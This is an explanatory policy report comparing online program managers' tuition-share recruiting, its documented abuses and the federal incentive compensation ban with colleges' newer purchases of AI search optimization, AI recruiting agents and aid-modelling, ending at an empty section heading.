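# Regulatory lessons from online program managers for outsourced AI optimization

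## What are online program managers, and what is outsourced AI optimization?

An online program manager (OPM) is a company that runs parts of a college's online degree programs, usually including marketing and recruiting. American colleges began hiring OPMs in large numbers after 2010, and many paid them a share of the new students' tuition. More recently, colleges have begun to buy AI optimization, which tunes AI systems, or the content those systems read, toward an institution's enrollment or revenue goals. Some vendors try to get ChatGPT to mention a college. Others run software that calls prospective students, or use predictive models to set scholarship offers.

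### What an OPM does and how colleges pay for it

The market analyst Phil Hill describes the bargain behind the first OPMs in On EdTech's *Risepoint Acquires Keypath's North American Business* (August 2026). A university wanted an online program but could not recruit across the country. A vendor had capital and a marketing operation, and would bear the risk that too few students would enroll in return for a share of tuition. Recruiting and marketing were the core of the business, but most OPMs also researched which degrees would sell, helped professors design online courses, provided technical support, and offered advising to keep students from dropping out.

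There is no settled definition of which companies count as online program managers, and the Department of Education has none of its own. Turner, Sun and colleagues, in *Financial Flows to Online Program Managers*, use an earlier definition based on whether the outside company takes part in managing the program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, drew a similar line in *Education Needs to Strengthen Its Approach to Monitoring Colleges’ Arrangements* (2022). It excluded companies that sell a single product, such as the software on which online courses run, and included firms that support short bootcamps as well as degrees.

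Recruiting is among the services that colleges most often buy from OPMs. In a 2019 survey that GAO obtained, 33 of 49 colleges with an OPM said the company recruited students, 31 said it marketed programs and 27 said it provided marketing analytics. An official at one public university told GAO that most online programs enroll students from within about 90 miles, and that a college cannot expect to compete outside its home state without an OPM's advertising. That university judged its OPM mainly by completed applications and enrollments.

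Colleges pay online program managers (OPMs) in one of two ways, though some contracts mix them. Under a tuition share, also called a revenue share, the OPM receives a percentage of the tuition from the programs it manages. It typically puts up the money to launch a program and recovers it from that percentage over the following years. Under fee-for-service, the college pays a set price for defined work, regardless of enrollment. The college then needs the money up front, which many nonprofit institutions cannot easily raise, and it bears the loss if few students enroll.

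Of the 32 surveyed colleges that bought recruiting from an OPM, 25 paid with a share of tuition. Sixteen of those gave up between 41 and 60 percent of tuition, and four gave up 61 percent or more. The sample is small, but Turner and colleagues also put the typical share at around 50 percent and say it can reach 80 percent or higher.

The amount a college keeps depends on both the OPM's percentage and what that percentage applies to, which varies by contract. Turner and colleagues quote an agreement between the OPM Everspring and a large public university under which scholarships and waivers do not reduce the company's payment. Suppose a program lists its tuition at $10,000, the university gives a student a $3,000 scholarship, and the OPM's share is 50 percent. The university collects $7,000, pays the company $5,000, and keeps $2,000. The OPM has taken about 71 percent of the net tuition,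 meaning listed tuition minus the college's own scholarships.

The contracts can also outlast a college's ability to pay. Concordia University signed a 20-year tuition-share agreement with the OPM HotChalk, became insolvent a few years into it and decided to close. HotChalk later sued for more than $300 million. Turner and colleagues call the case extreme.

Much of the federal law that bears on OPMs comes from Title IV of the US Higher Education Act, which governs federal student aid, including Pell Grants, Direct Loans and Work-Study jobs. Before its students can use this aid, a college must sign an agreement with the Department of Education and accept its conditions. One condition, the incentive compensation ban, forbids commissions, bonuses or other payments based on success in securing enrollments or financial aid. However, guidance from 2011 allows a college to pay an independent company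 a share of tuition when recruiting is one of several services the company provides. The agreement binds the college, and the department has no direct authority over the OPM, so when a contract breaks the ban, the department recovers the aid money from the college.

### From the boom to the market of 2026

The American industry grew out of efforts by public and nonprofit colleges to compete online with for-profit colleges such as the University of Phoenix and Kaplan. As Inside Higher Ed recounted in 2022, the public and nonprofit colleges doubted their own skill in digital marketing, and both established companies such as Pearson and new ones offered to supply that skill. Some for-profit colleges later set up companies to sell their online expertise to the nonprofit colleges trying to catch up.

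GAO reported that colleges entered at least 20 new OPM arrangements in 2010 and at least 165 in 2020, when the pandemic pushed teaching online. By July 2021, at least 550 colleges were using an OPM for at least 2,900 programs. About 90 percent of those colleges were public or nonprofit. Roughly 60 companies served as OPMs, and eight of them held about half of the arrangements. GAO's counts are minimums because they come from LISTedTECH, a market research firm that estimates it captures about 80 percent of OPM arrangements. Turner and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that a quarter of students in fully online four-year degree programs are in programs that an OPM at least partly runs.

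Investors were losing confidence in OPMs even as colleges signed up. 2U, the best-known OPM, was worth about $5 billion at its peak in 2018, according to New America's *OPM Watch* (2024). ICEF Monitor (2023) reported that by April 2023, 2U, Coursera and Keypath had each lost at least 75 percent of their market value in about two years. Pearson decided that year to sell its OPM business to a private equity firm, as its largest contract, with Arizona State University, was expiring. Wiley, another of the four biggest providers, also announced that it would leave the business, and its OPM unit became part of Academic Partnerships, now called Risepoint.

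2U went into bankruptcy in 2024 and came out without its old debt, keeping its university partners and its course platform, edX. Two years later, Hill concluded in On EdTech's *2U Layoffs and Other Observations* that the company had never worked out a new strategy. In August 2026 it was cutting staff again.

Part of the explanation is that the original bargain depended on few colleges having online programs. In the early 2010s, a company that was good at buying advertising could fill them. Now nearly every institution has some, more of them bid for the same search keywords, and each student costs more to recruit. Performance has also played a part. Neil Mosley Consulting's *Why are more university OPM partnerships ending early?* finds that only a small number of British partnerships have lasted more than five years, and attributes this to inflated enrollment projections and weak checking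 by universities before they signed.

New OPM deals in the United States have declined. Validated Insights, a marketing agency that serves colleges, counted 81 new partnerships in 2024 and only 18 in the first half of 2025. It estimated the industry's 2025 revenue at $3.37 billion, against a pre-pandemic projection of $8.25 billion. Among private colleges, 59 percent had no OPM and were not considering one.

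The agency also sees tuition shares shrinking and fee-for-service spreading, though how far this has gone is disputed. When Validated Insights presented fee-for-service as the new norm, Hill replied in On EdTech's *I Don't Buy It* (2025) that the agency had segmented the market badly and that people were seeing what they wanted to see. In August 2026, he still wrote that regional universities need outside capital and tuition-share options. Tuition shares have become less common but are still in use.

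Risepoint is the largest remaining online program manager. It bought Keypath's North American business in August 2026, gaining more than 20 university partnerships, and says it has more than 100 university and college partners in five countries. Private equity firms now own many companies in the industry.

OPMs are adopting AI themselves. An April 2026 analysis found that 70 percent of them use it for coaching, tutoring, content creation and curriculum mapping, according to Palmer (2026), in *Will AI Help Revive the ‘Stale’ OPM Market?*. Those are mostly teaching uses, so the figure does not measure how many OPMs use AI to recruit students. Risepoint's chief executive, Fernando Bleichmar, told Hill that universities need help moving beyond a view of student search based on Google rankings, which is closer to recruiting. An OPM that sells that help is also an AI optimization vendor, so the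 two industries overlap to that extent.

### How many students ask AI about colleges

Demand for AI optimization comes from a fast change in how teenagers look for colleges. The education company EAB surveyed more than 5,000 US high school students in October and November 2025. EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46 percent used tools such as ChatGPT in their search, up from 26 percent that spring, and that 18 percent had dropped a college from consideration because of information in AI-generated results. A quarter of the teenagers were having ongoing chats with an AI tool about their search (Education Week, 2026). They used the tools to find schools that suited them, discover unfamiliar ones and build lists for comparison. Among more than 2,500 parents, 57 percent had used AI to evaluate colleges, according to EAB's *More than Half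 of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026).

EAB sells marketing and enrollment services to colleges, so it benefits from news that AI is upending recruitment. The size of the jump is also a little uncertain. The 26 percent matches a figure from EAB's 2025 survey on student communication. According to Insight Into Academia's *How AI Is Reshaping College Recruitment*, that survey counted chatbots on colleges' own websites as well as ChatGPT. Students in the 2025 survey trusted AI chatbots less than any other source listed, and only 11 percent said they read AI-generated results when researching colleges online.

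However, students may see AI answers without looking for them. EducationDynamics, a firm that sells marketing and enrollment services to colleges, reports that 78 percent of education-related Google searches now bring up an AI-written summary. It also reports that 9.7 percent of applications in 2025 came from people who had not contacted the college before, up from 1 percent in 2020.

### Three kinds of AI optimization

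Sanchez (2026) reports in *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* that colleges now use AI in almost every part of their operations, from admissions and hiring to teaching, and that the advocacy group Student Defense concluded in a report that student protections have not kept pace. Three of these uses directly concern enrollment, and a vendor may do the work in each. They differ in their optimization target, the measured quantity that a vendor's system is tuned to increase.

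**AI-search optimization** means shaping web content so that AI assistants mention or recommend an institution. Marketers also call it generative engine optimization (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimization (SEO), which aims to rank pages high in a list of links. The University of Minnesota's *From traditional SEO to Generative Engine Optimization (GEO)* lists the usual methods: sticking to facts, answering likely questions directly, adding FAQs, and structuring pages so that language models can easily read them. The measure of success is how often AI tools cite the college and how many visitors they send. EducationDynamics, a firm that promotes this work, proposes a metric called "AI density" in its 2026 benchmarks, which tracks how often an institution appears as a cited source in AI answers.

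The sales argument is that an AI answer names only a few institutions. In *AI visibility is reshaping how students discover universities*, Bann, a strategist at an advertising agency, warns British universities that a student may never consider a university missing from the first answer. Bann adds that famous universities appear most often because many websites already mention them, and that the best-known university may not be the best fit.

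**AI recruiting agents** are software that calls, texts or emails prospective students on a college's behalf. The American Public University System (APUS), an online institution, began testing one in April 2026 on "cold leads," people who had shown interest and then stopped responding. APUS's *Re-engaging old leads with intelligent voice agents* describes pilots with four vendors. The university compares each vendor with its human call center, mainly by transfer rate, the share of leads the caller passes on to the admissions office.

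In the first pilot, the vendor Zeta Direct received 5,661 leads in April. Its agent transferred 7.7 percent of them, compared with 5.5 percent for human callers. In May, with 3,672 leads, the agent's rate fell to 5.3 percent and the human callers' rate stayed at 5.5 percent. The mix of people differed between the two months, so the drop is weak evidence that the software got worse, and two months are too few to show that it outperforms the call center. The university also tracks cost per transfer, compliance with telephone-marketing law, and how many people ask it to stop calling. Requests to stop matter because more than half of the students in EAB's 2025 survey said they would react badly to messages they thought were AI-generated.

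**Aid optimization** uses predictive models to choose scholarship offers that raise enrollment or net tuition. The models estimate how likely each admitted student is to enroll at a given price. EAB sells this modelling to colleges. Unlike the other two kinds, aid optimization affects the price a student sees, and the student may have no contact with the vendor.

OPMs and AI vendors are both outside firms that act in a college's name toward students and may gain when enrollment rises. An OPM paid a share of tuition gains directly, since each additional student adds to its payment. An AI vendor's gain depends on its contract. A vendor that charges per enrolled student has an incentive similar to the OPM's, while one on a flat subscription gains mainly by keeping the college satisfied. We still need to test whether the two are similar enough for the OPM record to serve as a guide to AI vendors.

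## What did companies paid a share of tuition do to enroll students?

At the University of Southern California (USC) and at least two other universities, fast growth with an OPM was accompanied by weaker admission standards or complaints of high-pressure selling. It is harder to establish how much of this the companies caused. Some of the evidence is federal loan data and signed contracts, and some is accusations that the companies deny.

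### What one more student was worth to an OPM

Suppose a degree costs $50,000, the online program manager (OPM) receives 50 percent of tuition, and it spends $10,000 on services such as advising and technical support for each student who finishes. The company has $15,000 left from each graduate after services, so it gains by spending up to that amount to recruit one more. Under a flat fee, the company earns nothing from an extra student and may have to spend money serving them, so it has no reason to recruit more people than the college has paid it to find.

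Defenders of tuition shares reply that the company also has a stake in keeping students enrolled. If a student leaves after a quarter of the degree, the college collects only $12,500. The table assumes the company has spent a quarter of the service cost by then.

| | Student graduates | Student leaves after a quarter of the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition collected | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Company's 50 percent share | $25,000 | $6,250 |
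| Cost of services | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Left to cover recruiting | $15,000 | $3,750 |

A company that had spent $15,000 to recruit the student who left would lose $11,250, so it has a financial reason to keep students enrolled. However, it can still profit from recruiting people who will probably drop out. An applicant who has a one-in-five chance of graduating, and will otherwise leave after a quarter of the degree, brings the company an average of $6,000 before recruiting costs. An applicant with a four-in-five chance brings in $12,750. If the weaker applicant costs $4,000 to recruit and the stronger one costs $12,000, the company makes $2,000 on the weaker applicant and $750 on the stronger. A student who drops out has paid or owes $12,500 and has no degree.

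Some contracts give the company less reason to keep students enrolled. When a student withdraws, a college may have to return federal aid to the government. Turner and colleagues examined 48 OPM contracts and found that the college may still owe the company a share of the returned money unless the contract excludes it. Other contracts raise the company's percentage as enrollment grows, and researchers told GAO that such clauses were becoming more common. In the example above, a rise from 50 to 55 percent would give the company another $2,500 per graduate.

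OPMs spent heavily on recruiting. In *An Opportunity to Revise OPM Contracts*, a memo to university presidents, Hall calculates that 2U spent 54 percent of its revenue on marketing and sales from 2016 to 2020. For the $50,000 degree, that proportion of the OPM's revenue would be $13,500 per graduate. Hall wrote the memo for the Century Foundation, a think tank that opposes paying for recruiting with a share of tuition.

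Colleges often let the companies decide how to spend this money. Hall found contracts that gave the OPM exclusive control of its recruiters' scripts, and others that let it treat marketing materials as approved if the university did not respond within 10 days. The Century Foundation later reviewed contracts from 29 institutions, collected in 2023 and 2024, and found tuition shares of 30 to 82 percent. Some of these contracts allowed the OPM to use a prospective student's information to promote programs it ran for other colleges. Evidence of how the companies used these powers comes from individual universities.

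### The USC social work degree

USC's school of social work launched an online master's degree with 2U in 2010. The school grew from about 900 students that year to 3,500 in 2016 and became the largest in the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Online degrees made USC the world's biggest social work school* (2019). 2U took 60 percent of the online tuition. The two-year degree cost up to $116,000, so 2U received almost $70,000 from a graduate who paid full price.

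USC's social work school had long required a 3.0 grade-point average. When cheaper online social work degrees appeared, including some that 2U ran for other universities, the school had trouble finding enough applicants and made more and more exceptions. By the late 2010s, about 40 percent of entering students did not meet the grade requirement or another stated requirement, and professors noticed that many of them struggled with graduate-level work. School officials and outside reviewers later examined the accounts and found that the school had lost money for at least two years and had come to depend on students who fell below its normal standards.

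In November 2021 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the program. By then the price was $115,000, and online students paid the same rate as students on campus. The Journal's analysis of Education Department data showed that recent graduates with federal loans had borrowed a median of $112,000. Half of them earned $52,000 or less two years later. USC offered very little grant aid, according to EWA's *$100K in Debt for a $50K Job*, a summary of an interview with one of the Journal's reporters. Graduates from 2015 through 2018 borrowed more than half a billion dollars, more than those of any other graduate program in the country.

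The debt and earnings figures come from government records, but the account of the recruiting comes from the Journal's own reporting, which a Los Angeles Times editorial, *USC tarnishes its reputation again, this time with for-profit recruitment tactics* (2021), summarizes. The Journal reported that USC drew up insulting profiles of the applicants it hoped to attract, aimed its recruiting at poorer students of color, and took people with weak grades to meet its enrollment goals. Within days, 2U's chief executive replied in *Affordable Online Education is Better for Students and Better for Our Business* (Paucek, 2021), denying that 2U had ever targeted low-income students, created the profiles or used them. Higher Ed Dive reported that graduates also sued USC, alleging misrepresentation and false advertising.

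The tactic most clearly tied to 2U was a website it ran, a "comprehensive directory" of programs. A few years before the investigation, people who searched Google for online social work degrees were likely to find it. The site listed USC first among its featured programs, and a reader who missed the fine print could have taken it for an independent guide. The Journal found an archived copy from 2017. 2U has since disclosed its role more prominently. The company also targeted prospective students on social media and employed a team of digital journalists, whose articles raised the profile of its degree programs.

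In *Postscript on FutureU Podast*, Phil Hill gives USC's leaders most of the blame because they set the tuition and admission standards and assumed that online revenue would not drop. He also faults 2U, which he says could see the tuition and student debt early on and should have advised USC on prices that graduates could manage.

2U had strong reasons to avoid that conversation, because USC's social work and teaching degrees supplied 94 percent of 2U's revenue in 2011 and 69 percent in 2013. The school's dean had reasons too. During a contract renegotiation, 2U donated $2.5 million to endow the dean's academic chair, and the dean recorded a message for Wall Street analysts praising the company. The dean also said that the university's leadership had tied deans' merit reviews to expanding online, though USC says it left such decisions to each dean.

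### Three other universities

In 2013, three former recruiters for HotChalk, the OPM for Concordia University in Portland, Oregon, which later closed, filed a whistleblower suit over the company's recruiting (Young, 2016, *Concordia gained thousands of new students*). They alleged that HotChalk ran its Phoenix call center like a "boiler room" and rewarded successful recruiters with baseball tickets and a trip to Las Vegas. They also said the company told recruiters to approve applicants regardless of their grades, to keep quiet about whom they worked for, and to tell hesitant students, falsely, that scholarships were available only for a limited time.

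Federal prosecutors asked to join the case in 2015. They said Concordia paid HotChalk 75 percent of online tuition, plus another 5 percent in years when the company exceeded 3,000 enrollments. Concordia denied the allegations, and HotChalk said no accurate conclusions could be drawn from them. The two organizations then settled for $1 million without admitting wrongdoing, so the claims about prizes and pressure remained allegations. Under the settlement, HotChalk agreed to take no part in admissions decisions, and Concordia agreed to stop tying scholarships to recruitment.

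Concordia's growth is better documented. The university had about 800 graduate students in fall 2009 and added 5,400 over the next five years. According to its tax filings from 2009 to 2014, it paid HotChalk a third of the money it took in.

The University of Texas System commissioned an investigation of its Arlington campus after anonymous complaints. Consultants from the firm Protiviti examined a "direct admit" policy that let online transfer students start nursing courses before the university had checked their academic credentials. Inside Higher Ed reports that Protiviti substantiated claims that the university was accepting unqualified students this way. University officials had put aside repeated warnings from admissions officers, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The university's president denied all the allegations and sent a 62-page rebuttal. The system's chief auditor wrote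 in a letter accompanying Protiviti's *Internal Investigation Report* that the consultants had made some edits in response but had not changed any conclusions.

The president's rebuttal named the vendor as Academic Partnerships, now Risepoint, which took half of tuition under its contracts with several other universities. The investigators blamed university officials for the admissions policy. They found that admissions standards fell in a program with an OPM, but they did not establish that the company asked for the change.

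St. Cloud State University in Minnesota also hired Academic Partnerships, signing a seven-year agreement in 2021 that gave the company half of the tuition. Enrollment fell from more than 18,000 in 2009 to about 10,400 in 2022, and administrators hoped online master's degrees would help close a budget deficit. The contract helped persuade the state's legislature to restrict tuition shares. New America's *How Minnesota Became the First State to Restrict Tuition-Share Deals* (2024) is sharply critical of OPMs but describes no deceptive recruiting at St. Cloud State. The dispute was mainly about money and control. The president of the faculty union said professors had already designed online programs that were enrolling students successfully. If so, the university was giving up half the tuition of some students it might have attracted anyway.

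The university then planned 11 undergraduate programs with the company. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota State system demands cautious approach for St. Cloud State online programs* reported that the state college system allowed only a few of them, and New America puts the number at three. Critics feared that the company would enroll students without caring whether they succeeded, leaving them with debt and no degree.

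The early results do not support this. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Cloud State sees early success with controversial online programs* (2025) reports that about 500 students were enrolled in the accelerated online programs by October 2025. Roughly 70 percent were staying, compared with a one-year retention rate of 65 percent across the university. These figures are encouraging, but the online group includes MBA students and adults returning to finish a degree, so the comparison does not show that Risepoint's support caused the difference. The university has added three more programs.

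### The case for the companies

OPMs took financial risks that many colleges could not. 2U said it invested up to $10 million in new degree programs before receiving any tuition. HotChalk said its services to Concordia cost $159 million from 2013 through 2015 and that it bore almost all of the risk. *Why Do Universities Outsource Management of Their Online Programs?* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 heads of online learning at American universities. They had considered OPMs to move quickly, get start-up capital, fill gaps in their skills, and learn enough to run programs themselves later.

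Some students gained access to a degree they could not otherwise have fit into their lives. One USC graduate, a single mother in Atlanta who worked full time, took classes in the evening while her child slept. She told the Los Angeles Times that everything about the program had been perfect. St. Cloud State's provost said that the university's recruiters could not reach working adults by visiting high schools, and that its online MBA served a larger proportion of women and students of color.

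The companies also argue that their interests match the students'. Paucek wrote that 2U paid all the marketing costs and earned little from students who dropped out, so it had a strong reason to recruit students who were prepared for the work. An Academic Partnerships representative told the Minnesota Star Tribune that when students stop progressing, "we stop being paid." As the arithmetic above shows, this argument is strongest when recruiting is expensive.

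Paucek added that 2U preferred low tuition because expensive degrees were harder to sell and the company paid for the extra marketing. The cheaper degrees did take applicants from USC, which gives his claim some support. But university staff told Glenda Morgan, an analyst at On EdTech, that OPMs had informally turned down their programs because the price was too low to be worth a partnership. Morgan had also heard of some OPMs pushing for higher prices and others pushing for lower ones (*Initial Evaluation of OPM Student Debt Claims*, 2023).

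Defenders can also cite a 2022 GAO report, which said that 16 audits and five program reviews had found violations of the incentive compensation ban since 2012, none involving an OPM. This does not show that OPMs obeyed the law, because GAO did not test any college's arrangement itself and the Department of Education had reviewed relatively few of them. The department's inspector general had also reached seven settlements in cases involving incentive pay, one of which concerned a college's use of an OPM for recruiting.

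### Did students do worse in programs that OPMs ran?

Individual scandals cannot show whether students generally fare worse with an OPM, and researchers have little data to find out. The Department of Education does not record which colleges have OPM contracts or how many students are in OPM-run programs. To compare programs, researchers must first identify which ones OPMs run, often from college websites and public records requests.

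Garrett's *Prove It* compared colleges that had signed with an OPM by early 2015 with colleges that had not, using the research firm Eduventures' analysis of federal data for fall 2012 and fall 2016. Fully online undergraduate enrollment grew 43 percent at the OPM colleges and 15 percent at the others. The gap for graduate students was smaller. Online enrollment more than tripled at some OPM colleges but stayed flat or fell at others. Colleges that hire an OPM have usually decided to expand, so some of this growth would probably have happened anyway. The comparison did not cover whether the additional students graduated.

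Morgan gathered tuition data for 25 highly ranked online master's programs in social work. Nine of the 11 most expensive worked with an OPM, and nearly all of the cheapest did not. But all 11 were at private universities, and the seven cheapest were at public ones. Online tuition also usually matched the campus price, which in most cases predated the OPM. Morgan concluded that OPMs are probably drawn to expensive programs and do not make them expensive. The data are consistent with that view but cannot confirm it, because the sample is small and too divided between public and private universities to separate the effect of the OPM from the effect of the type of university. Morgan looked for historical prices that might settle the question and found few.

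USC's split from 2U is a rough test of how these deals affect prices. USC ended the partnership in November 2023 and agreed to take over the online programs within 15 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USC cuts ties to controversial online degree company 2U* (2023). The Washington Monthly (2024) reported that nearly a year later, the list price of the online social work degree was about the same, and USC had paid $40 million to leave. The handover was still under way, so this is weak evidence of what the degree would cost in the long run. The Hechinger Report's *Spotlight swings to for-profit middlemen* found no definitive data on how these deals affect prices, though it noted that a college that gives up half its tuition will find it harder to keep prices low.

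Evidence on debt is more limited. At Simmons University in Boston, the two large programs that 2U supported, in social work and nursing, had median student debt about 15 to 16 percent higher than the library science program, which Simmons appeared to run itself. *Insights into Online Education and OPMs from the College Scorecard*, published by On EdTech, noted that these are different fields, so the gap could reflect the subject, the company or both. Concordia and HotChalk cited a high graduation rate and few loan defaults, and 2U cited its own transparency report, but none of the three had compared their students with similar students elsewhere.

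None of these comparisons follows similar students through OPM-run and college-run programs to see who finished, how much they borrowed and what they earned. The closest careful study is of private equity firms buying whole colleges. Eaton, Howell and Yannelis (2018) examined 88 such deals and 994 schools with private equity owners. They found that buyouts raised enrollment, profits, tuition and debt per student, and lowered graduation rates, loan repayment and graduates' earnings. This suggests that stronger profit incentives can harm students when federal aid pays much of the bill. But an owner directly controls teaching budgets, prices and admissions, while a college with an OPM keeps at least formal authority over them, so the harm from a tuition share could be considerably smaller.

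## What does the federal ban on recruiter commissions forbid, and what does the 2011 exception allow?

The incentive compensation ban seems to prohibit colleges from paying a share of tuition to an online program manager (OPM) that recruits, because the company earns more with each new student. But colleges sign such contracts because the Department of Education allowed them, under certain conditions, in a 2011 letter. Critics argue that the department had no authority to do this.

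### The abuses behind the 1992 ban

In 1990, Senator Sam Nunn led an investigation into schools that depended on federal student aid. Some held contests that gave cash or other rewards to the recruiters who contacted or enrolled the most students or submitted the most loan applications. Complaints at the time mainly concerned for-profit schools, according to *Incentive Compensation*, a memo from the Postsecondary National Policy Institute (PNPI). Nunn's report recommended banning commissions, bonuses and salary incentives for recruiters.

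When a student enrolls with a federal loan, the recruiter keeps the commission even if the student drops out. The student still owes the loan, and the government loses money if the student cannot repay. At a 1991 hearing, Representative Maxine Waters said that commissioned recruiters should be banned, or controlled so that they had no incentive to enroll as many people as they could.

Congress added the ban to the Higher Education Act in 1992, and it is now codified at 20 U.S.C. 1094(a)(20). Colleges in the Title IV programs may not pay commissions, bonuses or similar rewards that depend "directly or indirectly on success in securing enrollments or financial aid." The ban covers "persons or entities" that recruit or admit students or decide on aid awards. It applies to public and nonprofit colleges as well as for-profit ones (GAO, 2010).

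### What the regulation covers

The department defines the terms of the ban in 34 CFR 668.14(b)(22). The rules described here were in force in August 2026, according to *Standards for Participation in Title IV, HEA Programs* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The regulation covers outside companies that recruit or admit students, as well as a college's own admissions office. It also covers individual employees who recruit students, admit them or award federal aid, and any more senior employee responsible for that work. A vice president in charge of recruiting therefore cannot receive a bonus for filling a class. A college may share profits with staff who have no part in these activities.

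A banned payment can be money or anything else of value, apart from a fixed salary or wages. The baseball tickets and Las Vegas trip that HotChalk's former recruiters described would be banned if employees won them by enrolling students. A recruiter may receive a raise for good work, but the raise cannot depend at all on enrollment numbers. Multiple pay changes in a calendar year break the rule if together they make a recruiter's pay depend on enrollment.

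The regulation is worded more broadly than the statute because it bans payments based "in any part" on enrollment, a phrase the department added in 2010. A recruiter's bonus is unlawful even if enrollment accounts for only a tenth of it and punctuality for the rest.

The ban also covers indirect payments for enrollment. Paying $500 for each new student is a direct payment, while an indirect payment depends on something that rises with enrollment, such as tuition. Student Defense's *You Can't Bundle That* quotes the department's 2011 statement that it generally views payment based on tuition as an indirect payment for success in recruiting. A college therefore needs an exception before it can pay a recruiting company a share of tuition.

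"Securing enrollments" includes any form of contact with a prospective student, such as advising before admission, scheduling a visit to the enrollment office, or helping with a financial aid application. A recruiter therefore cannot receive a bonus for each appointment booked, even if no one enrolls.

The definition covers recruiting activities until the student completes the program. The U.S. Department of Education at first took this to mean that colleges could not pay recruiters for students who graduated, but it dropped that view in 2015 after a court challenge. A college may now pay a recruiter a bonus when a student graduates, but not when the student enrolls.

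General advertising falls outside the ban. In the 2011 letter, the department separated marketing, such as "broad information dissemination," from recruiting, which includes information or solicitations aimed at individuals. Under that distinction, a billboard is marketing and a phone call to someone who asked about a degree is recruiting. The University of Vermont's *Federal Ban on Incentive Compensation for Student Recruiting*, a guide for its staff, also lists solicitations to individuals and contact with prospective students among the activities the ban covers.

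Colleges may also buy contact information for prospective students, but they cannot pay according to what those people do next. For example, a college could pay a website $40 for every name and phone number the site supplies, but it could not pay only for people who book an appointment or add $100 for each one who applies.

One exception lets a college pay commissions for recruiting foreign students who live abroad and cannot receive federal aid. An American university can, for example, pay an agent in India for each Indian student the agent recruits. The exception does not cover foreign universities that pay commissions to recruit Americans with federal loans. In February 2026, a firm that recruited Americans for British universities agreed to pay $1.3 million to settle such a case, according to the *Audit Alert* (2026) from the Education Department's Office of Inspector General.

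### Twelve safe harbors and their removal

The statute left colleges unsure whether they could pay a recruiter a salary that depended partly on enrollment, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2010). The department answered questions case by case, and its answers led to differing interpretations. In 2000 it ordered a for-profit chain, Computer Learning Centers, to repay more than $185 million for basing recruiters' salaries on enrollment. The chain closed a few weeks later, and colleges and members of Congress pressed for clearer rules.

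Tuition shares were already in dispute. In 2001 the department's inspector general audited Olivet Nazarene University and William Penn University, which shared tuition with contractors that recruited for them, and suggested that the contracts broke the ban. The department rejected that view the next year, according to *Written Comments* (2023), in which 2U and edX defend tuition shares.

In November 2002 the department published 12 "safe harbors," arrangements that a college could use without violating the ban. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Program participation agreement* (2010) lists them. Colleges could adjust a recruiter's salary up to twice a year, run bonus plans for nearly all full-time staff, pay clerical workers who answered inquiries, and reward managers who did not supervise recruiters. Owners could take profits in proportion to their stakes, and students and alumni could receive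 token gifts worth up to $100. Colleges could also pay recruiters for students in programs without federal aid, for contracts with employers who covered at least half the tuition, or for students who finished a year of study.

The safe harbor for salaries forbade only adjustments based "solely" on the number of students recruited, admitted, enrolled or awarded aid. A college could therefore base a recruiter's raise largely on enrollment, as long as it also considered another factor.

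The remaining three concerned outside companies and the internet. One let colleges pay for online recruiting that informed students about a college, referred them to it or let them apply. Another let colleges share tuition with companies that did no recruiting. The last, safe harbor L, allowed this even with companies that did recruit, provided that the individual recruiters did not receive banned payments.

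The U.S. Department of Education also reduced the penalty for violations. In a 2002 memo, Deputy Secretary Bill Hansen wrote that improper recruiting did not make the recruited students ineligible for aid, so a college would usually face a much smaller fine instead of having to repay the aid. The department reversed this policy in 2015 and told its staff to recover the losses that violations caused. It can also require a provisionally certified college that has broken the ban to hire a monitor and submit its recruiting scripts for approval.

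In June 2010 the department proposed removing all 12 safe harbors. It said that "unscrupulous actors" routinely used them to get around the law and that the statute was clear without them. The removal took effect in July 2011. A trade association of for-profit colleges sued, and in 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the new rules but told the department to explain parts of them better. At a later stage of the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2014) said that colleges could still award merit raises, but not for a recruiter's success in securing enrollments.

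### The bundled services exception

On March 17, 2011, after publishing the new rules but before they took effect, the department issued a "Dear Colleague" letter, GEN-11-05, titled *Implementation of Program Integrity Regulations*. Eduardo Ochoa, the assistant secretary for postsecondary education, wrote in the cover letter that the guidance did not change the regulations (Ochoa, 2011). However, the enclosure allowed colleges to share tuition with some companies that recruit. PNPI reports that the department issued this bundled services exception at the request of a handful of companies developing the OPM business model.

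In the letter's Example 2-B, a company that closely resembles an OPM provides marketing, help with applications, recruiting, support for online courses, technology, internship placement and career counseling. The college may pay the company based on the tuition its work generates, if the arrangement meets the letter's conditions. Three of those conditions were not in the 2002 safe harbor.

| Condition | Safe harbor L (2002) | GEN-11-05 (2011) |
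|---|---|---|
| The company provides several services | Yes | Yes |
| The company does not pay its own recruiters for enrollments | Yes | Yes |
| The college does not pay separately for recruiting | No | Yes |
| The company is unaffiliated with the college | No | Yes |
| The college decides how many students enroll | No | Yes |

The company must provide a bundle of services, so a firm that only recruits cannot take a share of tuition. The department has never set a minimum number of services or said how much of the bundle can be recruiting. 2U asked for clearer guidance in 2023. A company could in theory add a few inexpensive services to a recruiting operation and call the result a bundle.

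The college may not pay separately for recruiting. If it paid a company 40 percent of tuition for technology and course design and another 10 percent for recruiting, the 10 percent would be a commission. A single payment of 50 percent for all of these services would meet this condition, although the company would earn the same amount from each additional student.

The company must also be independent of the college it serves and of any other institution that teaches students. If the same owners controlled both, they could both set admission standards and profit from the recruiting. The department called the company's independence, in its business and its decisions, "a significant safeguard." GAO reported in 2022 that the department had faced questions about how to judge a company's independence.

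The college, not the company, must decide how many students to enroll and whom to admit. The U.S. Department of Education's *Notice of interpretation regarding misrepresentations by third-party service providers* (2025) added that a college cannot contract out the counseling function to a company that recruits for a share of tuition. The company's employees therefore cannot call themselves admissions counselors. The 2011 example, however, includes career counseling. *Incentive Compensation*, a summary for colleges from the Western Interstate Commission for Higher Education (WICHE), lists "counseling" among the permitted services without distinguishing career counseling from the counseling that colleges cannot contract out.

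Finally, the company cannot pay its own recruiters commissions, even though the company itself may earn more when a program fills. The firm that recruited Americans for British universities admitted paying its recruiters bonuses for applications and for students who attended. The government cited these bonuses in its complaint as one reason the firm did not qualify for the exception.

### Do the conditions remove the incentive?

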